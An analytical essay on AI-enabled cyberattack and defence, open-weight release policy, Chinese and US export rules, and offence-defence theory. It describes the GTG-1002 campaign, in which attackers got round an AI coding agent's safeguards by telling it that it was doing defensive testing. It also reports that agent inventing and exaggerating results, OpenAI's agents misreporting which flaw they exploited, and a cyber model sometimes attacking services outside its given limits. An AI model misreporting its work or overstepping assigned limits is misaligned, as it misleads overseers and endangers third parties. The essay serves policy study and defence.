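One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It scores how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. A model might first make the program crash, then read and change its memory, and finally run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never reached the final stage. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

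In "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

The results are preliminary. The testers could run only a few of their usual tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and its designers had deliberately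 left a path through it. Kimi K3's single success therefore shows that it can break into a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it a way in.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may partly explain the gap between partial and complete exploits. A closed model that refuses to write exploits gives developers who train on its outputs few examples to learn from. This is a reasonable guess, but the testers did not investigate it. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

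### Should governments restrict open release?

Defenders of open release argue that governments should judge it by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what attackers could do anyway. Attackers already have ordinary hacking tools, stolen accounts with closed providers, and every open model published so far, so one more model of similar ability may change little. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers find open models useful, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without one.

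Defenders of computer systems use open models too. Hugging Face used them in its response to OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder. Open models also protect users against losing access, as businesses in allied countries did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge for countries without a leading developer, alongside negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. They warn that this hedge is politically exposed because it relies mainly on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models.

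The case for restriction rests on the fact that a developer cannot recall the copies of a published model if it later proves dangerous, whereas it can still release a model it has withheld. The argument that a release adds little marginal risk is also weaker for the first open model at a new level of ability than for later ones. Before that first release, anyone who wanted such help had to get it from a provider that could watch for misuse and close accounts. A series of releases can also add up to a large change even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last.

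While a release is delayed, users and researchers go without the benefits of open weights. Most of these losses end when the model comes out, whereas a dangerous release is permanent. This supports delaying the release of unusually capable models more strongly than it supports a permanent ban, although the value of the delay depends on what people do to prepare.

Developers can also remove a dangerous ability before publishing a model. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent did this with some of the cyber functions of its Hy4 model in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing material about cyberattacks from the training data cost-effective but imperfect. Developers can filter biological data in the same way. Users can try to restore the knowledge with further training, but that takes more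 effort than removing a model's refusals. For hacking, the harder problem is that the relevant knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming.

A strong practical objection to restriction is that one country's rules do not bind developers elsewhere. If the United States had banned open releases in the summer of 2026, attackers could have downloaded Chinese models, which were the most capable available. The objection is weaker if China also restricts its developers, as it has now proposed to do.

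### The American and Chinese positions

The United States does not generally restrict open-weight models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine certain models up to 30 days before release. The White House gave companies the details in August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites people familiar with the plan, the reviews cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Submission is voluntary. American open-weight models are exempt at first, though officials may ask to test them if their abilities advance sharply. The exemption makes some sense while open-weight models trail the leading ones, but it excludes from review the releases that nobody could later correct.

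The US government is more worried about Chinese models. The Defense Department and some other agencies already ban them from their systems. NDTV reports that in November officials were considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, hoping to discourage it without a ban. A ban would be disruptive, since the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese, and Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer service.

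MacCarthy proposes that an independent body set safety standards for all models, and that American hosting companies carry foreign open-weight models only if those models meet the standards. This would keep untested models off the most convenient sites, and companies that care about the law would probably comply. A determined attacker could still download the weights from a host in another country.

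Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that the United States should spread its AI as widely as possible, because foreign customers who cannot buy American systems will turn to competitors. He makes an exception for rival states and military capabilities. In support, he says that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos at hacking. If he means GLM-5.2, AISI's tests do not support this, because GLM-5.2 performed at the level of closed models from before Mythos.

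On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights or source code if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best in certain abilities. Running such a model on computers abroad would count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API would not. The proposal would ban exports of some technologies, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

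The size conditions would cover few existing models. In October, ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations and only four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The ranking condition could cover many more, since the draft does not specify whose rankings count and includes measures such as worldwide usage.

The draft does not ban open release. It exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry says it will grant automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry presents the controls as a way to keep dangerous tools from criminals and other malicious users while supporting open research. It is unclear how officials would treat the first publication of a large model, since the model is not exempt until it is public. ChinaTalk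 points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

China's expanded export controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. If other Chinese companies do the same with their largest models, open-weight models could again fall further behind closed ones, even without a ban in either country.

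## What the offence-defence balance is and what shifts it

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack. When a capability spreads, attackers and defenders both get it. Slowing its spread makes people safer if the capability helps attackers more, but could leave hospitals and power companies worse protected if it helps defenders more.

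### A ratio of costs

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war between states. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed it in a 1978 article on the "security dilemma", in which a country arms to protect itself and frightens its neighbours into arming too. The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier, because each country has more to fear from waiting. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain that Jervis meant both how much each side gets for what it invests and how much a country gains by striking first. Most later writers have kept only the first of these meanings.

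In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann expressed the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage.

Governments can badly misjudge the offence-defence balance. Before the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire had made it much harder to take territory, and historians often say that Europe failed to foresee years of trench warfare because its leaders had not noticed this change.

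The ratio also depends on what the attacker wants. The Course Correct, a blog, gives the example of a mountainous country with a small population. An invader might have to outspend the defenders three to one to seize half of the territory, but only match their spending to seize all of it, because there would be too few defenders to cover the whole country.

### Why cyberspace has no single balance

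In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) argues that the balance depends on the skills and technology of the organisations involved. She therefore thinks it is misguided to claim that cyberspace favours attackers in general, as many officials and analysts believe. She defines the balance for a particular pair of opponents, using the value of each side's operation minus its cost.

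Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. It exploited four Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on her article, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders and did relatively little damage. Sabotaging machinery often costs more than preventing the sabotage. By Slayton's definition, the operation could still have been worthwhile if the attackers valued delaying Iran's programme highly enough.

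Slayton's brief attributes most of attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. The same hacking tool could therefore be nearly useless against a well-run bank and devastating against a neglected hospital network. However, Slayton wrote before AI models could do much of the work of attacking or defending networks. A model that supplies missing skill could lower costs for the attacker, the defender or both.

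The journal article *Deception and Detection* predicts that automation will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers need to deceive people creatively and machines are less suited to that. This is plausible for attacks that rely on trickery, but it applies less to software that spreads by itself from one unpatched computer to the next.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the offence-defence balance can shift even when both sides double their spending, which a fixed ratio such as 3:1 rules out. If a country can afford a wall along only half of its border, an invader can go through the gap, and the wall achieves little. If both countries double their budgets, the defender can close the gap, and the invader's extra money may not make up for that. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany invaded there in 1940.

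Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of zero-days the attacker gets is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

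Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each flaw with probability p, and defenders independently find and fix each one with the same probability. Attackers can then use, on average, 100p(1 − p) flaws. AI tools that make searching easier for everyone would raise p.

| p | Flaws attackers find | Usable flaws if every machine gets the fixes | Average usable flaws per machine if 60% of machines get the fixes |
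|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 41 |

If every machine gets the fixes, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. At p = 0.1, defenders have found only one of the attackers' ten flaws, so most of their work has gone into flaws nobody was about to use. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used a similar argument in 2005 to suggest that searching for flaws does defenders little good. But at p = 0.9, defenders have found 81 of the attackers' 90 flaws.

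The late gain almost disappears if the fixes reach only 60% of machines. The average is then N·p(1 − 0.6p), which peaks at about 42 and is still 40 when both sides find everything. If a share c of machines gets the fixes, the average peaks at p = 1/(2c). When c is one half or less, every improvement in the tools leaves the average machine more exposed.

Controlling access to advanced AI could give defenders better tools than attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side searches for them independently. If both sides find half the flaws and every machine gets the defenders' fixes, attackers can use an average of 25 flaws per machine. If defenders find 90% instead, that average falls to 5. But if only 60% of machines get the fixes, the same improvement reduces the average only from 35 to 23. Giving defenders better tools is worth much less when their fixes don't reach many machines.

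The example treats all flaws as equally serious, and it counts flaws rather than successful break-ins, which other defences might stop. It ignores timing, although a fix can't prevent an attack that happens before it is installed. It also averages across machines, although attackers can choose their targets. At p = 0.9, if the same 40% of machines miss every fix, all 90 of the attackers' flaws still work on those machines.

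The example makes two other assumptions, and dropping them could change the result in opposite directions. It assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little programming expertise now use AI to write software that ends up in company systems. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would favour defenders, so they consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run, they expect it to benefit defenders who can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

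Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the advantage to shift from offence to defence wherever four conditions hold: fully covering a weak point stops attacks there; enough investment can cover every weak point; lower investment leaves gaps that the attacker can find; and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, on average five of ten missiles get through, or 50 of 100. The ship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. So increasing the numbers on both sides helps the attacker at every scale. Drones that can hover and coordinate might eventually form such a wall, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain.

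### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Fixes also matter to whether researchers should publish knowledge that attackers could use. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually tell a program's maker about a flaw first and the public later. The critics argued that attackers would find out anyway and that defenders need to know what they are facing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether this reasoning works in other fields.

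Publishing a discovery helps attackers only if they can use it and would not otherwise have had it. A well-funded state laboratory might have made the discovery itself, and an amateur might not understand the paper. The people who gain most are able to apply a discovery but not to make it. An AI model that could turn a paper into working instructions would add to this group people who could not have used the paper on their own.

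How much publication helps defenders depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. Software does well on all three. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many programs install updates automatically, and a website's owner can fix the site for all visitors at once.

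Human bodies can't be patched the way software can. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (there is still no vaccine for HIV), so publishing a way to make a dangerous virus may help attackers without giving defenders anything they can use. Physical locks can have a similar problem. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to abandon the master-key system, which is expensive for a hotel or an office block.

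Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think they should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The same reply applies to the claim that one more open-weight model adds little risk, since every developer could say this about its own release. The reply works best where developers can agree on a rule, and is less persuasive to a company whose competitors will publish regardless.

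Researchers can also publish only part of their work, for example by describing a result without releasing the code, or releasing the code without the trained model. Each additional release makes the work easier for both attackers and defenders to use. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse, so a decision about what to publish would also have to weigh the ordinary benefits of sharing research.

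### Organisations that fall behind

A software patch protects only those who install it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that spend little on security, depend on old software and are slow to install updates. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. These figures do not measure what share of machines was up to date.

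The WannaCry attack of 2017 exploited such a delay. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, but the attack still encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

Even well-funded defenders can fail to patch a known flaw. Equifax, a large American credit agency with its own security staff, learned of a serious flaw in its web software in March 2017. It patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application, because it relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers got in through that application in May and stayed until the end of July, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that Equifax automate its patching and make a complete inventory of its systems.

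Most organisations with poor security have avoided this kind of disaster, and Murphy and Stone think the main reason is that skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Suppose that breaking into a small firm costs $2,000 in expert labour and brings in $500 on average, so no profit-seeking criminal would try it. If AI reduces the cost to $100, the firm becomes a worthwhile target even though its security hasn't changed. Murphy and Stone add that AI could let less skilled people attempt attacks and remove some of the clues that help police trace attackers.

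AI also makes it more dangerous to delay installing patches. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning that information into a working attack used to take considerable skill. Murphy and Stone report that one researcher did it for a flaw in widely used networking software by asking GPT-4 to analyse the patches. They also report that one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model far weaker than those of 2026, to exploit several serious flaws within hours. After a patch is published, attackers are therefore likely to have a working attack before slow organisations install the patch.

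AI can help these organisations too. It could keep the kind of inventory that Equifax lacked, and small firms benefit automatically when a large supplier uses AI to fix the software they all use. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage eventually in spotting intruders on their networks. But every organisation has its own mixture of systems, so connecting such tools takes money and staff. Some also have to wait for suppliers to issue fixes. After researchers discovered Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that secures internet connections, users of some industrial equipment waited weeks for a fix, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got one.

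Murphy and Stone predicted a sharp rise in attacks on such organisations by reasoning about costs, not by measuring a trend. Their argument would be weaker if small organisations moved to online services that the supplier keeps up to date, since a larger share of machines would then get fixes without any work by the user. Many may have little incentive to move, because part of the harm from an attack falls on others. When criminals use stolen customer data, the customers bear much of the harm, and a 2021 attack on one American fuel pipeline company led to panic buying across the South. Laws or subsidies that speed up patching could therefore protect people from models that already exist, which neither access control nor a development limit would do.

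### Is the idea too vague to guide policy?

A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that scholars became confused about how to measure the balance and even which variables matter. Glaser and Kaufmann were already responding to similar criticism in 1998. If the balance depends on the attacker, the target and the aim, a government can learn very little from a general statement that AI "favours offence".

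A measure of the balance also does not show by itself how much harm to expect. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. This result concerns states that can deter one another, so it gives little reason to expect less harm from terrorists when offence has a very large advantage.

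Strengthening one defence can weaken another. In a story from The Course Correct, a country builds walls along its borders to keep out an invader. Another neighbour has never used its contagious biological weapons because it feared the disease would spread back to its own people, but the walls remove that fear.

The blog also proposes a single number for a rivalry in which either country might attack first, but this number can easily mislead. In its example, country A must spend three times as much to attack B as B spends on defence, while B can attack A for a sixth of what A spends on defence. The blog multiplies the two ratios, gets one half, and concludes that both countries have reason to prefer attack. The ratios alone don't establish this. If A pays 3 to attack and 6 to defend, while B pays 1 for either, the ratios are the same, but only A saves money by attacking.

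The idea is still useful in a narrower form, despite these objections. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) accepts that experts disagree about which side cyberspace favours, but treats whether and how AI will change the balance as a useful question. Answering it requires comparing two situations rather than judging a whole field. An official assessing a particular model could ask several questions, some with measurable answers: which attackers would gain something they could not get elsewhere, whether defenders could fix the weaknesses the model exposes, and how long the fixes would take to reach most of the affected systems.

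*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six factors to examine and treats society as a whole as the defender. The first is the model's raw capability, which a development limit would restrict. Access control can change the next four: who can use the model, how easily they can adapt it, how it spreads, and what safeguards it has. The last is the surrounding society, including laws and international tensions. The paper does not weight the factors, so the list cannot be used to determine whether a release is safe on balance.

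Corsi and colleagues also point out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, which is a reason to restrict particular skills, such as help with viruses, rather than whole models.

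## Attack and defence in cyberspace

Attackers usually break into a company's network by finding a flaw in its software, or learning of one that somebody else has published, and building an exploit for it. The exploit gets them onto one machine, and from there they move through the network until they reach the files or controls they want. Many attackers get in without an exploit by trying default passwords or tricking an employee.

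Defence also has stages. Someone finds the flaw, a programmer writes a fix, the software's maker distributes it, and each organisation using the software installs it. If the fix comes too late, security staff may still catch the intruder inside the network.

AI can speed up all of these stages, but so far it has sped up some much more than others. The best models can find flaws and build exploits within hours, while many organisations still take weeks to install a fix.

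### Finding flaws

Programmers have automated the search for flaws for decades. Fuzzers feed a program random or malformed input and record what makes it crash. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would make a program follow each path through its code. These tools test far more cases than a person could, but a fuzzer may never generate the rare combination of inputs that triggers a flaw. A language model can analyse the code for likely oversights and write tests to check for them. This may be how Mythos Preview found a flaw in video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times.

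AI's success rate at finding and patching software flaws is rarely known, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. DARPA, the US military research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in open-source software. Over two years, ending in August 2025, teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found. Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of review.

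AI has also found flaws that attackers already knew about. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine, in July 2025. Only attackers had known of the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed a flaw in its Firefox browser, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had helped to find, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, which suggests that several contestants had been relying on the same flaw, though they may have had other reasons.

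In November OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated all of them as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that Mozilla had already hardened the browser with several generations of frontier models. A program that one model has searched thoroughly may therefore still contain flaws that the next model can find. Defenders have to repeat the search with each new generation, preferably before attackers get a model of the same ability.

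### Building exploits

Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take rare expertise. In mid-October OpenAI tested how far AI could replace that expertise on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* claims that the company's system validated 948 flaws in one run and wrote a patch for each. Every flaw lets a person with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it, known as root access. An attacker would still need some other way onto the machine first.

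Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a system in which one group of agents selected the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. Other agents searched those parts for flaws, tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, and wrote exploits against machines with the usual protections switched on.

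| Step in OpenAI's Linux run | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that agents reported within 12 hours | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents then reproduced, in 30 hours | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Previously unknown flaws among the 948 | 588 |

The run cost $1.2 million in computing charges, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. Two hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. OpenAI's figure leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and checked its results, but even ten times the cost per flaw would be less than the smaller prize.

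Newer models seem to account for much of the improvement. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same system. OpenAI also says its agents used ten techniques that outside experts in kernel exploits had never seen.

All the Linux figures come from a company that was about to launch the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads like marketing but advises readers not to ignore the results. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different flaw from the one assigned. This would matter little to an attacker, who would control the machine either way, but a defender who trusted the agents' account could patch the wrong flaw and leave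 the dangerous one open.

### Entering and moving through a network

Once inside, an intruder has to work out what is on the network, collect passwords and get from one machine to the next. This used to take a team of experienced operators. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, an AI model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the attackers built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and told the agent it was running defensive security tests. The agent surveyed networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own activity. The attackers stepped in only at a few decision points.

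The campaign mostly used ordinary open-source tools, but it was new in automating so much of the work against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. The campaign is good evidence that AI can save attackers labour, but weaker evidence that it can get them into systems they could not otherwise reach, since the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses.

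In March 2026 the NCSC reported that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of an attack on a simulated network as the best model of eighteen months before. If progress was steady, the number of steps doubled about every seven months. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. No model finished the attack. Assuming that a future model succeeded once in a hundred attempts, at £65 an attempt, each break-in would cost the attacker £6,500 on average, which is little compared with the ransom that a large company might pay.

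Days later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six. OpenAI reports two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and seven in ten for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance. The overall progress is clearer, because no model had finished the attack before April.

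Such jumps can come from modest gains in reliability. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each step, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. It must succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish a 32-step attack 30% of the time, and at 98.9% to finish 70% of the time. An improvement of less than three percentage points at each step therefore more than doubles the rate of complete break-ins. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that fails, so this calculation only illustrates why success in long attacks can rise suddenly.

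### Detecting intruders

Each step also gives defenders another chance to notice an attack, which AISI's simulation leaves out because nobody is watching the network. If defenders had a 2% chance of detecting an intruder at each of 32 steps, the intruder would finish undetected about half the time. With a 5% chance at each step, that would fall to 19%. The NCSC's finding that current models are noisy matters because noise makes detection more likely. However, detection stops an attack only if somebody responds in time, and a model can complete in minutes what used to take a person hours.

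Defenders have long used automation too. Early security software looked for known pieces of malicious code. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) reports that by 2018, up to 94% of the malicious programs researchers discovered could change their own code to avoid such checks. Security companies therefore moved towards machine-learning systems that can recognise an attack from its behaviour. More recently, companies that monitor other firms' networks say AI has cut the time needed to investigate an incident from hours to minutes.

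It is hard to tell how much damage defensive AI prevents. IBM's 2024 study of data breaches found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security lost over $2 million less per breach on average. Organisations that can afford such tools probably also have better staff and newer software, so the tools may account for only part of the difference.

### Why finding is faster than fixing

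Before a report of a flaw can protect anyone, the person who maintains the software has to confirm that the flaw is real and that the proposed patch removes it without breaking something else. Even AI companies have trouble keeping up with this work. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had found several hundred Linux crashes he hadn't had time to validate. He held them back because he did not want to burden the kernel's maintainers with unchecked reports.

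Models can take over part of the checking. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, points out that a second system can try to reproduce each crash and discard false alarms before a person sees them. OpenAI's agents did this for Linux. But reproducing a flaw is easier to automate than deciding whether a patch belongs in software that billions of people use. If each of OpenAI's 948 patches took four hours to check and merge, the whole set would take one maintainer about two years of full-time work. Linux has many maintainers to share that work, whereas a smaller project may have one volunteer. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that maintainers face more reports with the same time and resources, and offers security engineers who review findings before passing them on.

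Press accounts differ on how many of the Linux flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says that the owners of the software had patched everything OpenAI found. OpenAI claims only that it generated patches for all 948 flaws, and maintainers must accept a patch before it reaches users. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers by early November, and work on other fixes was continuing. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the 81 Firefox flaws, which implies that some were still unfixed.

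When OpenAI's ten days of scanning and analysis ended, the main Linux code already contained fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws. Another 43 had fixes in preparation, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299. Other researchers had probably found the 61 and the 299 independently, rather than maintainers responding quickly to OpenAI, because the two groups add up to 360, exactly the number of flaws that OpenAI did not count as previously unknown. That is more than a third of the total. If the flaws that attackers' tools find overlap to the same extent with those that defenders' tools find, many of them will already have a fix on the way. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect more searching to favour defence in that case.

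The overlap helps only the computers that receive the fix. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but a new Linux kernel has to pass through the companies that package it for servers or phones, and then an administrator usually has to restart the machine. Attackers can study the published patch in the meantime. Suppose a company installs every fix after 14 days, and attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit. The company has then installed the fix before the exploit exists. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is vulnerable for 13 days. One day is plausible, because an older Claude model helped to exploit serious flaws within hours in the 2025 test. Many organisations take far longer than 14 days to install fixes, as the victims of WannaCry did.

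Attackers can learn from patches, so they do not need the best model. OpenAI expects that less capable models may also be able to build exploits once a flaw is disclosed. Restricting the strongest models can delay attackers' discovery of new flaws, but it does much less to protect a company that leaves disclosed flaws unpatched.

So far, attackers seem to be exploiting more flaws as more are discovered. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* cites Google figures that show monthly disclosures more than doubling between the start of 2026 and October, with exploited flaws on a similar path. If both numbers doubled, attackers would be using the same share of known flaws, but defenders would face twice as many dangerous ones. The figures do not show how many organisations suffered break-ins or whether AI was involved. More hopefully, Linus Torvalds,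 who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes now seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, though he was not sure.

### Will defenders come out ahead?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect defenders to cope if governments help them prepare. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that fuzzers and symbolic execution engines have for years been better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, yet they became a standard part of defence. Defenders funded much of the tools' development and could use them more effectively than attackers because they had fuller access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should be subject to extraordinary restrictions when society absorbed the earlier tools without any.

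The fuzzing precedent applies well to the search for flaws, because a company can run an AI model on its private source code and test machines, while an outsider may have only the finished program. It applies less well to the later stages of an attack. A fuzzer could find a crash, but a skilled person still had to turn it into an exploit and operate inside the victim's network. A shortage of people with these skills protected many poorly defended organisations, and AI agents are now reducing that shortage.

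Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers gained a large temporary advantage when self-spreading malicious software first appeared, and that teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real danger this time. They recommend paying for security testing and repairs in such places, because they think restrictions on models can gain a few months at most. The history they cite gives some support to optimism about the long run, but organisations can still lose their data during the transition.

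Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agrees that automation has helped defenders on balance so far, but gives three reasons why that might change. One is the cost of running the best models. If a thorough search takes a great deal of computing, a defender may not be able to afford it for every system, while an attacker can pick a single target. Few organisations could spend the $1.2 million that OpenAI's Linux run cost to examine one piece of software. But once someone has paid for that search, everyone who installs the resulting fixes benefits. The argument is therefore strongest for software that only one organisation uses, because nobody else will pay to examine it.

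Another reason is speed. Russia's cyberattacks played only a modest part in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Withers explains that a sophisticated operation takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which makes it hard to coordinate with an army. An AI system that could run a whole attack by itself would remove much of this difficulty and leave people less time to calm a crisis. When Withers wrote in September 2025, models had shown only early signs of this ability. They have since completed simulated attacks from beginning to end, but in AISI's tests they have never done so against a network that anyone was defending.

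The remaining reason is that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. A criminal whose agent crashes a victim's server loses one target, while a hospital whose security agent crashes a server can harm its own patients. This difference matters less as models become more reliable. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided attacking a service outside the limits it had been given 94.49% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 99.93%, so the failure rate fell from about one in 18 to one in 1,400. If that result holds outside OpenAI's tests, it would be safer to let such an agent work inside a hospital network. Unreliability also hampers attackers to some extent, as it did when the AI used in the GTG-1002 campaign invented results.

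The evidence best supports Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about widely used software whose makers have good tools and can update it automatically. Withers's worries apply more to everything else. Evidence that attackers were breaking into fewer organisations even as researchers disclosed more flaws would support that optimism more generally.

### Who gains and who loses

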